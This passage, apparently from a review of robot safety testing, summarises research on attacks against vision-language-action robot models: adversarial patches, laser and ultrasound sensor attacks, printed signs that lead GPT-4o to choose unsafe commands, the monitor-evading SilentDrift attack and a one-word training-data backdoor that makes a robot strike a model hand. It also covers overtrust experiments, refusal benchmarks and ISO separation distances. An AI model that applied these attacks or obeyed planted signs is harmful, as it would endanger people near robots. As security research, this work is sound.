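Hui Lu and colleagues also tried a patch on a real robot whose model they treated as unknown. They ran three tasks three times each, and every run failed. If the nine runs were independent, the failure rate was at least about 72%, with 95% confidence. But they describe these trials as qualitative and give no success rate for the robot without the patch. The trials therefore show that the attack can transfer to a real robot, but give little evidence of how reliably it does.

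Some patches may work by causing the policy to mistake them for part of the robot. Taowen Wang and colleagues noticed that several of their patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) found that the patch produced robot-like features at its own location in the model's vision system and greatly weakened the features at the arm's real location. A policy misled this way misjudges where the arm is, as it would with a frozen wrist camera.

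### Disturbed cameras and microphones

*Phantom Menace* (Xuancun Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports direct attacks on robots' sensors. Lasers, projected light, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound can blind a camera, blur its picture or add coloured stripes to it. Signals that people can't hear can drown out a spoken instruction or add a false one. The paper assumes an attacker who can send such signals but has no access to the robot's software and doesn't know how its model works.

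The researchers, whose paper appeared at AAAI 2026, first simulated six camera attacks and two microphone attacks in LIBERO. They then used the settings from those simulations to attack a real Franka Panda arm, fitted with two cameras and a microphone, as it tried to pick up a block and put it down. The table compares the simulated and real results for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT. The simulated figures are percentage success rates averaged over the four groups of tasks, with camera attacks at their strongest setting. The real figures are successes out of ten.

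| Disturbance | π0, simulated | π0, real | OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 10 | 97 | 8 |
| Laser blinding | 53 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| Projected image | 91 | 1 | 93 | 1 |
| Laser colour stripes | 76 | 3 | 83 | 0 |
| Electromagnetic colour stripes | 93 | 6 | 96 | 0 |
| Electromagnetic image cuts | 76 | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| Ultrasound blur | 61 | 1 | 45 | 0 |
| Drowned-out instruction | 18 | 0 | 62 | 7 |
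| Added false instruction | 78 | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The simulated and real results agree strongly for the microphone attacks, but the camera attacks did far more damage on the real arm. A projected image barely affected either model in simulation, yet each model succeeded in only one of ten real trials with it. Xuancun Lu and colleagues still conclude that the simulated and real results agree strongly.

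One possible reason is that the researchers adapted the real arm's models with only an hour of demonstrations, which may have made them more fragile than the LIBERO versions. The real disturbances may also have been stronger than the simulated ones. A control test on the real arm with a harmless disturbance, such as an ordinary lamp shining on the table, would have helped to separate these explanations.

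The results for speech depend on how much a model relies on the instruction. Without a usable instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 10.2% of the time on a group of LIBERO tasks in which the scene stays the same and only the instruction changes. It succeeded 97.6% of the time on another group, in which a model can infer the task from the objects. OpenVLA-OFT also follows language closely, which made it the model most vulnerable to false instructions.

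The false instruction in the simulator was to ignore the user and stay still. A robot that obeys fails its task without touching anything, which is a mild failure unless somebody was relying on the robot. Under attack, the real arm also dropped objects, hit things, grasped the wrong object or moved erratically, but the study gives no counts for each of these.

### Misleading text in the robot's view

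Models that can read text in images may also obey it. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this with printed signs and a small robot vehicle. They parked a second vehicle directly in front of it, so the correct command was to stop. They then took photos in various positions and lighting conditions and had a vision-language model choose a command for each.

GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the vehicle ahead and 92.5% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, the rates were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. In one case, GPT-4o mentioned in its explanation that moving forward could cause a collision, then recommended it because the sign suggested it was safe.

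These percentages measure which commands the model chose in response to photos, not how often collisions occurred, and a separate emergency brake could have overruled the model. Burbano and colleagues also tested the full control loop in a drone simulator. The drone had always chosen the safer of two roofs, but it landed on the hazardous one in 92% of runs when that roof had a misleading sign.

For the physical control, they removed the sign instead of replacing it with a blank or irrelevant one. The closest substitute for such a control is their test on simulated images of roofs. Signs with carefully chosen colours but less suitable words led GPT-4o to the wrong roof in 6.3% of cases, compared with 72.8% for the full attack. The wording evidently matters a great deal, so the mere presence of a sign probably explains little of the physical result.

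Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at distinguishing a sign from an order. People nearby can also read the signs, which is a disadvantage for the attacker, but GPT-4o also followed signs in Chinese and Spanish, which those people may not understand.

Researchers have also shown that people can use carefully worded text to talk language-model-controlled robots out of their safety rules.

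### Tampering with the software

An intruder with access to a robot's software can interfere with it without deceiving its sensors. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on exploitable weaknesses in ROS and on network attacks that disrupt a robot's navigation. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), another survey, describes an attack called SilentDrift that adds small errors to the policy's chunks of future actions. The arm gradually drifts off course while its overall plan stays the same, so a monitor that checks only the plan would not detect it.

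*Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a demonstration from IROS 2026, a robotics conference. Researchers used a method called MuTRAP to plant a hidden behaviour in a robot by poisoning a small part of its training data. A single word then triggered the behaviour, and the robot attacked a model of a human hand with a toy knife.

The tampering Koetsier describes takes place during training and doesn't involve breaking into a running machine, though his headline calls the robot "hacked". In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, the tampering leaves a malicious fault that lies dormant until somebody says the trigger word.

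According to Koetsier, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time across various robot models, and the robot's main program looked normal in security checks. He doesn't give the number of trials or say what counted as a success. The demonstration shows that a trigger word can make a real robot move violently, but not how easily someone could poison the training data of a commercial one.

Ordinary testing is a poor defence against this kind of tampering. Thirty thousand clean trials wouldn't reveal the hidden behaviour if nobody used the trigger word, and the 3/n rule applies only to conditions the trials sample. A manufacturer with a legal duty to prevent tampering would therefore have to protect its training data as well as its finished robots.

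### How much an attacker needs to know

Critics often object that attack research assumes inside knowledge that real attackers wouldn't have. This objection is strong for patches. *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024) found that patches worked better the more the attacker knew, and Hui Lu and colleagues' patches had little effect on π0.

However, inside knowledge can be easy to get. OpenVLA is public, and when a company builds its robot on a public model, attackers can practise on that model. In the study of visual-proprioceptive consistency, the attacker designs a patch on the public model without knowing the tasks for which others later retrain it. The fall from 98.25% to 5.75% for one version of OpenVLA-OFT suggests that retraining alone is weak protection.

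The objection is weaker still against sensor attacks and misleading signs, which worked without access to the model's internals. Such "black-box" attacks can still rely on some knowledge of the target. Xuancun Lu and colleagues chose their attack settings in simulation, using the same four kinds of model that they later ran on the real arm. Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the robot's task and system prompt (the standing instructions its model receives) and can query the model beforehand.

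The physical requirements may be the greater obstacle for these attacks. An attacker has to aim equipment at the robot's sensors or put up a sign in view of its camera. That is harder in a locked factory than on a public street, so the same robot may need a different threat model in each place.

### Defences and their side effects

Simple image filters did little to stop patch attacks. Taowen Wang and colleagues tried compression, blurring, added noise and a reduced range of colours, but their attack still worked against most of these. In Xiaofei Wang and colleagues' tests, compression lowered the attack success rate only from 81% to 79.2%, and blurring only to 80.2%.

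Xuancun Lu and colleagues instead retrained their models with simulated camera attacks in 30% of the examples. With ultrasound blur at medium strength, OpenVLA's average success rose from almost zero to 44%, and OpenVLA-OFT's rose from 68% to 97%. Against projected images, OpenVLA improved by less than three points. In undisturbed runs, retraining lowered OpenVLA's success by 2.9 points and OpenVLA-OFT's by 0.7. The researchers report an average drop of about 3%, which matches only the OpenVLA result.

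The paper describes this as robustness to unfamiliar disturbances, but the test used the same six types of camera attack as the training. It also ran only in simulation, where camera attacks had done much less damage than on the real arm. A harder test would let the attacker search for new disturbances against the retrained model, because a defence has to lower the maximum damage across all disturbances in B.

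Success in undisturbed runs can also hide abilities that a model has lost because of a defence. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) studied attacks that use coloured light to mislead SmolVLA, a small robot model. The usual defence, training on images with altered lighting, taught the model to ignore colour. It still did well on greyscale images, but in real tasks that depended on colour it succeeded at most 48.8% of the time without any attack, compared with 78.8% for the undefended model.

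Watanabe and colleagues then changed the training to preserve colour information. On a real arm, this version succeeded in 95% of colour-dependent tasks without an attack and 88.8% under attack. Testers would miss the damage the usual remedy does if their tasks didn't require the robot to tell a red cup from a blue one.

Misleading signs raise a similar problem. Burbano and colleagues discuss defences but do not test any. A robot that ignored all writing would be safe from this attack, but a driverless car sometimes has to obey a road worker holding up a sign. They argue that the robot should instead judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and task.

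## Experiments with people: misunderstanding, overtrust and fatigue

People can cause problems with robots without meaning to. They may trust a guide robot too much and follow it the wrong way. They may think a jammed robot arm is still working and wait for it to finish. Or they may ask for "the bowl" when there are two, and the robot picks the wrong one. Researchers need volunteers to study how people judge robots, but they can use simulation to study how robots respond to instructions, by changing the wording and keeping everything else the same.

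### A guide robot in a staged fire

Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its reliability warrants. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, which Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech presented in 2016, describes the best-known experiment on overtrust. The researchers asked volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

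The researchers filled the hallway outside the closed conference room door with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. The team also tested other failures on 16 more people. For several volunteers, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told them it had broken down. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette says that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it, and three left through the marked exit. That means 11 of the 16 people in the smaller tests followed it.

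The 26 may not have made a mistake. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several explanations that the researchers considered. The participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. Students may also trust technology more than other people do.

The smoke is also a problem because it filled the hallway that led back to the entrance. Leaving by the familiar door meant walking into the smoke, while the robot was pointing away from the apparent fire. A robot that gets lost on the way to a conference room may still give correct directions to the fire exits.

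The experiment also can't show that a bad record makes no difference. Everybody followed the robot, whether its record was good or bad, so the situation may have been too persuasive to reveal a moderate loss of trust. Only 13 people saw the robot perform badly first. By the formula for a clean record, up to 21% of people like them might have refused to follow it.

The results of the smaller tests are harder to explain without overtrust. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still did not leave the way they had come in, and some headed for the room even though furniture blocked it. The only way the researchers found to stop people from following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency itself.

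The same team got a very different result in two online experiments, which recruited 106 and 129 people (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017, *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*). Each person went through a virtual maze twice and decided before each round whether to use a guide robot. One robot could reach the exit within 30 seconds, another took a roundabout 90-second route, and a third stopped in a corner. Poor guidance lowered self-reported trust by 53%, and these reports largely matched people's decisions to use the robot (φ = 0.745, where 1 is a perfect match).

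People in the maze experiments chose before the round began, with no smoke in the room and no robot already pointing the way. Georgia Tech's explanation is that the robot in the smoke may have become an authority figure under time pressure. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their participants, buildings and the choice they offered, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the emergency.

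### Later tests of overtrust

Close replications of the staged fire are scarce. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) calls in-person evacuation experiments daunting, partly because the emergency has to seem real, and describes a virtual-reality system to replace them. Alan Wagner, who worked on the original experiment, doubts that laboratory results carry over to real emergencies. In his 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, he identified only one evacuation experiment with a physical robot outside his team's own work, in which the robot persuaded about 12% of the evacuees to follow it.

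Other evacuees may be one reason for the gap between 12 percent and 26 out of 26. According to *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), people in earlier simulations often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that people were more likely to follow the robot against a simulated crowd if it explained its directions. This helps if the robot is right, but a robot with an out-of-date map could give an equally convincing explanation for wrong directions.

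People also defer to robots in simulated military decisions. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in uncertain images. When a robot disagreed with them at random, participants reversed their judgements. This is clearer evidence of overtrust than the staged fire, because random disagreement contains no information about who is a civilian. A physical robot had no more influence than one on a screen, though people trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike.

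In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to side with the robot, and their most common explanation was that the person had forgotten or overlooked something. That can be sensible, since a log is often more reliable than memory. But many were likely to follow the robot's recommendation even when they suspected a malfunction or third-party interference, which is worrying if the recommendation is about medication.

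*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, found some evidence against overtrust. Participants in a military setting received advice on ethical decisions from either a robot or a human. Several said they did not trust the morals of a computer, and none of those advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly. However, few people would admit to following advice blindly, so the absence of such reports is weaker evidence than a count of how often participants changed their minds.

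Bets are another way to measure what people expect from a robot. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants watched videos of a robot trying to put a water bottle in the trash. Before each attempt they decided whether to bet on the robot, and each lost bet cost them $2 of their payout. The researchers chose one of the videos at random from a set of eleven so they could compare how different failures affected later bets. A bet depends on what the person thinks the robot will do next, whereas a questionnaire about "trust" may also measure whether the person likes the robot.

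### Noticing that the robot has failed

People can adjust their trust after a failure only if they notice it. While preparing the maze experiments, Robinette and colleagues tried four other kinds of failure and dropped them all because participants took too long to recognise them or never did. One robot searched everywhere except the place where the exit was, then started again, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another kept driving into a wall near the exit, and participants did not understand that it was colliding.

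Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 52 studies on how robots communicate failures, how the failures affect people, and what reduces the damage. They concluded that robot design did not yet let untrained users deal effectively with faulty or unexpected behaviour. There was so little research on robots that they also drew on work about computers and other machines. *Helping or watching it happen* (2026) describes much the same difficulty. Engineers can classify a failure by its technical cause, but users have to guess the cause from what they see the robot do.

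Some experiments make sure that every participant notices the robot's failure. In *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, people worked with an industrial robot on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a larger disc may never lie on a smaller one. After three puzzles without a fault, the robot showed a wrong position for a disc. In half of the conditions, the position also broke the rule about disc sizes, which made the failure harder to understand. Participants then had to press a mock emergency button, so that nobody missed the failure. This makes the groups easier to compare, but the experiment can't show how many people would have pressed the button unprompted.

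A robot can also show people where it will move next, before anything goes wrong. *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* tested this with an industrial robot and eye-tracking equipment. The study had 42 participants in three groups of 14, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could miss a small one. The researchers then repeated the whole study to check whether the effects were robust, which makes the design much more convincing than a single run with groups of that size.

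Even a user who knows that the robot is stuck may not be able to do much about it. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people who used a navigation robot over three weeks. In the third week, the robot repeatedly failed to get around a slanted wall. Participants had to call for help, either themselves or through the robot, and explain that they were stuck before an actor moved the robot by hand. Several said afterwards that they would feel uncomfortable asking strangers to move it, especially because it was heavy.

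### Apologies and explanations

The researchers who staged the fire also tested ways for a robot to regain trust, using a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants. After making a mistake, the robot apologised, promised to do better or gave extra reasons to trust it. Each approach could work when the robot next asked the person to follow it, but not immediately after the mistake. The later message may have had more effect because it came just as the person had to choose whether to follow.

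These results are useful only for robots that deserve to be trusted again. A robot with the same fault can play the same apology. A better test would compare how often people follow the robot when it is right and when it is wrong:

benefit of the message = change in following when right − change in following when wrong

If an apology raises both rates by 20 percentage points, the benefit is zero, and people have only become easier to mislead.

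The set-up in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* would suit such a test. A robot picks ten boxes, one at a time, and the participant approves or rejects each one by comparing its serial number with the number on a monitor. Participants can therefore check the robot's work themselves, which nobody could do in the smoke.

People can also make mistakes, and robots often fail to detect them, as Giuliani, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions*. Recent tests of instructions show that vision-language-action models often fail in this way.

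### One word can decide whether the robot succeeds

In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) changed single words in instructions. In simulation, π0.5 succeeded in 100% of runs when told to "switch on the stove", but in 2% when they replaced "stove" with "hot plate". On another stove task, it succeeded every time with "fire up the stove" and 6% of the time with "turn on the stove". The older π0 moved a purple eggplant onto a sponge 69% of the time, but only 8% of the time when the instruction left out "purple", although its developers had trained that version on reworded instructions to prevent such failures. Writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised its success rate by 44 percentage points.

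These are the most extreme cases from a deliberate search, so they don't show how much a typical rewording matters. Watts and Cui ran each phrase 50 times on π0.5 and 72 times on π0, so gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the smaller gaps probably are due to chance, because the researchers tested 426 pairs of phrases on π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons. They estimate that about 21 pairs would look significant by luck.

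On tasks from π0.5's final training, 44% of the pairs differed significantly, compared with 5% on other tasks, about what chance would produce. Convoluted phrasing lowered success from 97% to 47% on the trained tasks, while success on the others stayed at around 50% whatever the wording. The model seems to have learned to use language mainly on the tasks in its final training, and there it depends on particular words.

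This also helps explain why earlier studies found the opposite. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that models were largely insensitive to changes in wording, and that further tests showed they tended to ignore the instructions completely. That matches the memorised movements Zhou and colleagues found.

Watts and Cui's remedy is to rewrite the user's instructions without changing the policy. A language model used the scores of thousands of phrases to write 10 to 20 rules, such as never replacing "plate" with "dish". Before each run, another model rewrote the instruction to fit the rules. This improved π0's success rate on new tasks by 16–27% in relative terms, and raised π0.5's success rate on trained tasks from 93.6% to 97.8%. Rewriting helps when a request is clear but uses unfamiliar words. If the request is ambiguous, rewriting it may only make the robot carry out the wrong interpretation more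 reliably.

### Robots that act without a valid request

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six models no instruction. They used the LIBERO tasks that share one simulated kitchen, with 200 starting positions per condition. A robot counted as holding still only if its arm stayed within five centimetres of where it began, touched nothing and completed nothing. No model held still in any run. The results were the same when the instruction was "do something" or "xxx".

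The table gives percentages of runs. The last two columns show how often each model still completed a normal, valid task after the researchers added a safeguard.

| Model | Valid task completed | Some task completed with no instruction | Valid task, with a warning added | Valid task, with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0 | 43.5 | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| GR00T N1.7, retrained | 92.5 | 63.0 | 88.0 | 91.5 |
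| π0.5 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 73.5 |
| SmolVLA | 75.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 67.5 |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5 | 30.5 | 82.0 | 95.5 |
| Evo-1 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 80.0 | 87.5 |

SmolVLA's gripper touched the stove in 198 of the 200 runs, so its 2.5% is not a sign of caution. The training data probably explains these results. Every demonstration pairs an instruction with a movement, and some developers delete moments when the arm is still, so the models were trained on no examples of waiting.

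Instructions did influence which task the two GR00T models did. When Jang and colleagues asked for a different task in the same kitchen, the models completed it in 92% and 96% of runs. But the models also started a task when the request was impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", and completed some other task in 61% and 73% of those runs.

The warning in the table was the sentence "if no task is given do not move", placed before the instruction. It did not stop any model in any run. It made three models complete more unrequested tasks and left SmolVLA almost unable to do valid ones.

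The gate worked better. It calculates the robot's first actions twice, once with the user's instruction and once with an empty one. If the two results differ by no more than the policy's normal random variation, the arm stays still. For five models, the gate stopped at least 96% of runs with an empty or meaningless instruction. For π0.5, it let through 34% of the runs with "xxx" and wrongly blocked 22% of valid ones. An impossible request such as "paint the cabinet red" could also get past such a gate, because it may well change the robot's first actions.

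Jang and colleagues also retrained a GR00T model to stay still when it had no task. It then completed no tasks and almost never touched anything when the instruction was empty or meaningless, though with the models from two of the three training runs, the arm often drifted by more than five centimetres. The retrained models had learned to recognise sentences that don't look like tasks, but when the request named an object that wasn't there, they still completed some task in 66–70% of runs.

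### Failing is not the same as refusing

When a robot doesn't complete an impossible task, it may have refused or failed. Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, tried to tell these apart. They rewrote LIBERO instructions so that they contradicted themselves, named a missing object, described the scene wrongly or asked for something physically impossible. They paired each run with a baseline that had the same starting position but a valid instruction.

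The eight models still completed the original task in 22.5% (OpenVLA) to 77.2% (π0.5) of runs with an invalid instruction. Hou and colleagues also looked only at runs where the model failed with the invalid instruction but succeeded with the valid one. In these runs, the gripper moved on average 59–74% as far towards the original object as it did in the baseline. Part of this movement may be coincidental, because on a small table a robot that reaches for a neighbouring object also gets closer to the original one. But the arms also slowed very little, which is hard to reconcile with refusal.

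An added request to check whether the task was valid had mixed effects. It lowered π0-FAST's completion rate by 20.8 points on invalid tasks, but also by 38.8 points on valid ones.

Many robots have a separate planner, usually a vision-language model, that could catch a bad request before it reaches the policy. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models on 6,069 requests with photographs of the scene. All the requests were ambiguous, impossible or based on a false assumption, so the models should have asked a question or declined. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so most often, in 39% of cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google made for robots, did so in 16.5%.

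The models detected missing objects more often (41.3% on average) than ambiguous ones (2.6%). If there were several wooden blocks, they usually picked one. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 less likely to decline, possibly because the extra reasoning went into finding a workaround.

Some of these choices seem reasonable, though Yeke and colleagues' rules treat every one as a failure. Someone who asks for a wooden block to be moved may not care which one, and most people would tire of a robot that always asked.

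A prompt with instructions on when to decline and an example of each type of bad request raised Gemini Robotics ER's refusal rate from 18.2% to 93.6% on a sample of 1,000 requests, and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 15.4% to 88.6%. However, the benchmark contains no valid requests, so a robot that declined everything would score 100%. It lacks the comparison with valid tasks that showed π0-FAST's improvement was only apparent.

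Other researchers have tried to build systems that ask for clarification. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands, and that clarifying questions brought the results closer to what users wanted. Its researchers have not yet extended the method to moving robots. In *ProGAL-VLA*, Darabi and Trivedi (2026) measure how widely a VLA's attention is spread over the objects in the scene, and use this measure to decide when to ask. This raised the share of ambiguous requests that led to a question from 9% to 81%, without lowering success on clear ones.

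### How a robot can decide when to ask

A robot needs to ask for help often enough to avoid mistakes such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave, but not so often that it becomes useless. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called KnowNo that sets this balance with a statistical guarantee.

For each request, a language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The language model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1. These confidences may be badly wrong, so the developers first collect N example requests for which they know the right answer. Each example gets a score,

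score = 1 − confidence in the right answer

which is high when the model had little confidence in the right answer. If the robot may fail in a share ε of cases, the cut-off q is the score in position

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

when the scores are in order from lowest to highest. With a new request, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q. If one option remains, it acts. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

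Suppose the developers have 19 examples and want the robot to succeed 85% of the time. Then k = 20 × 0.85 = 17, so q is the 17th score out of 19. If that score is 0.78, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.22. Here are invented confidences for two requests:

| Possible meaning | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl | 0.48 | 0.88 |
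| Metal bowl | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Both bowls | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Bowl beside the microwave | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Something not listed | 0.03 | 0.01 |

For the vaguer request, the plastic and metal bowls both pass 0.22, so the robot asks which one the person means. For the other request, only the plastic bowl passes, so the robot acts without asking.

If the new request is of the same sort as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among the 20 scores. In 17 of those 20 cases, or 85%, the score is no higher than q and the right answer stays on the list. This guarantee holds even if the language model is overconfident, because its mistakes on the examples move the cut-off.

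A stricter target makes the robot ask more questions. For 95% success, k = 19, and the cut-off depends on the worst of the 19 examples. If the model's confidence in the right answer was only 0.06 in that example, the robot keeps every option above 0.06 and would ask about the metal bowl even when the person has clearly said "plastic". Nineteen examples are also too few in practice. Ren and colleagues used 400, and adjusted the cut-off so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the example sets they might have drawn.

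In tests on real robots, KnowNo came close to its targets but often asked for help. An arm that sorted toy food by a simulated person's preferences completed 74% of its tasks, against a target of 75%, and asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. Without any help, it completed 38%. A mobile robot in an office kitchen had a target of 85%. It chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks, because KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan and not the robot's grip.

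The guarantee has other conditions that would be hard to meet in a home. The person has to answer correctly, the language model has to receive an accurate description of the scene, and new requests have to resemble the examples. Even then, 85% is an average, and the failures could all occur on one unusual type of request, such as those involving metal in the microwave. Testers should therefore report dangerous mistakes separately.

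Later methods try to ask fewer unnecessary questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024) found that its method asked about clear requests much less often than KnowNo did, and left unsafe options on the list less often. *LBAP* (2024) adjusts the confidences with Bayesian inference and compares methods by their success rate at each level of human help. This is fairer than comparing success alone, because any robot can do well if it hands every decision to a person. The design of the whole service has to account for how many questions the available people can answer.

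### Hours of watching a robot that works

A question from the robot at least gets the person's attention, but someone who supervises a reliable robot often has to notice a problem unprompted, after hours without incident. Psychologists call this a vigilance task. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed more of these double jumps after the first half hour.

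Supervising a vehicle can produce a similar decline. In a 2018 experiment by Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton, people spent 40 minutes in a simulated automated car, watching the road for hazards. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. They also found the task demanding, although the car did all the driving.

A falling detection rate can have two causes. The person may have become worse at telling a problem from normal operation, or more reluctant to report one. Researchers separate these by also counting false alarms. With H for the share of real problems that the person reports and F for the share of normal events that they report by mistake, sensitivity is

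d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose a supervisor starts a shift with 90% detections and 10% false alarms, and ends it with 70% and 2%. Sensitivity is about 2.6 both times. The supervisor can still tell the difference but now waits for stronger evidence, perhaps because almost every earlier suspicion turned out to be nothing. A rest break may not change that, whereas a clearer warning signal could.

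Takeover tests, in which a person has to resume control, need to measure what happens afterwards as well as the reaction time. A driver can grab the wheel within a second and still steer into the next lane.

The greatest difficulty is that real failures are rare, so researchers have to cause them, usually several per session. Volunteers may also expect something to happen. The frequent failures and this expectation probably make them more alert than an employee in the sixth month of an uneventful job. Remote staff who look after many robots can instead get too many requests at once.

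Most experiments on trust in robots are too short to fill this gap. The Towers of Hanoi study took about 35 minutes per person, including questionnaires. In *The Development of Overtrust*, from 2021, 110 participants imagined a 28-day safari with a robot that prepared food, and went through 28 occasions on which they used it. This method can show how expectations develop as good or bad experiences accumulate, but it can't show boredom or tiredness, because nobody spent 28 days with the robot.

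In the three-week study, blind participants agreed more strongly each week that the robot should ask people to move out of the way. A single session would have recorded only their initial hesitation. However, the study was small, and three weeks of guided walks are very different from months of supervision.

Over months, tiredness also becomes hard to separate from habit. An experienced supervisor may look away because it is late in the shift, or because the robot has worked every day so far. Researchers could compare new and experienced supervisors at the start and end of a shift. A drop in attention during the shift would suggest tiredness, while lower attention among experienced supervisors than among equally rested new ones would suggest habit.

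Employers could collect such data by staging harmless faults during ordinary shifts, much as airports insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. The faults would have to be rare, because the job would no longer be uneventful if supervisors saw one every day.

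## Tests for people entering the robot's workspace, and what standards and laws require

A supervisor may stop paying attention and miss somebody walking up to a robot, so industrial safety standards call for protection that works without a supervisor. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its integration into a workplace with tools, sensors and fences. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition with the 2011 edition. Part 2 now contains most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

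### Stopping before contact, or limiting its force

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* lists four ways for people and robots to work together under the 2016 specification. In one, the robot stands still while a person is in its area. In another, a person guides it by hand. The other two let the robot work by itself with people nearby. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from a person that it can stop before they touch. Power and force limiting allows contact but limits its force.

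An ordinary robot can provide the first of these protections. According to *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario*, robots built for collaboration cost 50% to over 100% more than ordinary ones, and adding sensors to an ordinary robot can be better. The robot then slows down as somebody approaches, which also shortens the time it needs to stop.

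The 2025 edition drops the term "collaborative robot". Hartmann and colleagues explain that the new edition treats collaboration as a property of the whole application, including the workpiece and the program. This seems right, because an arm that moves gently enough to touch a person safely is still dangerous if it is holding a knife.

### The distance a robot needs

The separation formula is in an annex to Part 2:

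S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S is the protective separation distance, the smallest gap that lets the robot stop before contact. This table shows the calculation for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1.0 metres per second. The values are illustrative.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | How far the person walks while the robot reacts (T_r) and brakes (T_s) | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
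| v_r·T_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| S_s | How far it moves while braking | – | 0.15 |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | Allowances for a hand reaching past the sensor's detection line, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | – | 0.30 |
| S | | | 1.19 |

More than half the distance comes from the person's own movement. Now suppose that the sensor data is half a second old. The reaction time becomes 0.6 seconds, and

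S = 1.6 × 0.9 + 1.0 × 0.6 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 2.49 metres

Every further second of delay adds 2.6 metres (v_h + v_r multiplied by one second) to the required distance. If a sensor freezes, no fixed distance is enough, so the safety system has to check the age of its data and stop the robot when the data is too old. A tester can check this by freezing the sensor and then moving a dummy into the robot's area.

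The formula also works in reverse, to find the highest speed the robot may have at a given distance. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses it this way. If the robot brakes with a constant deceleration a, and A stands for the three allowances together, the limit is

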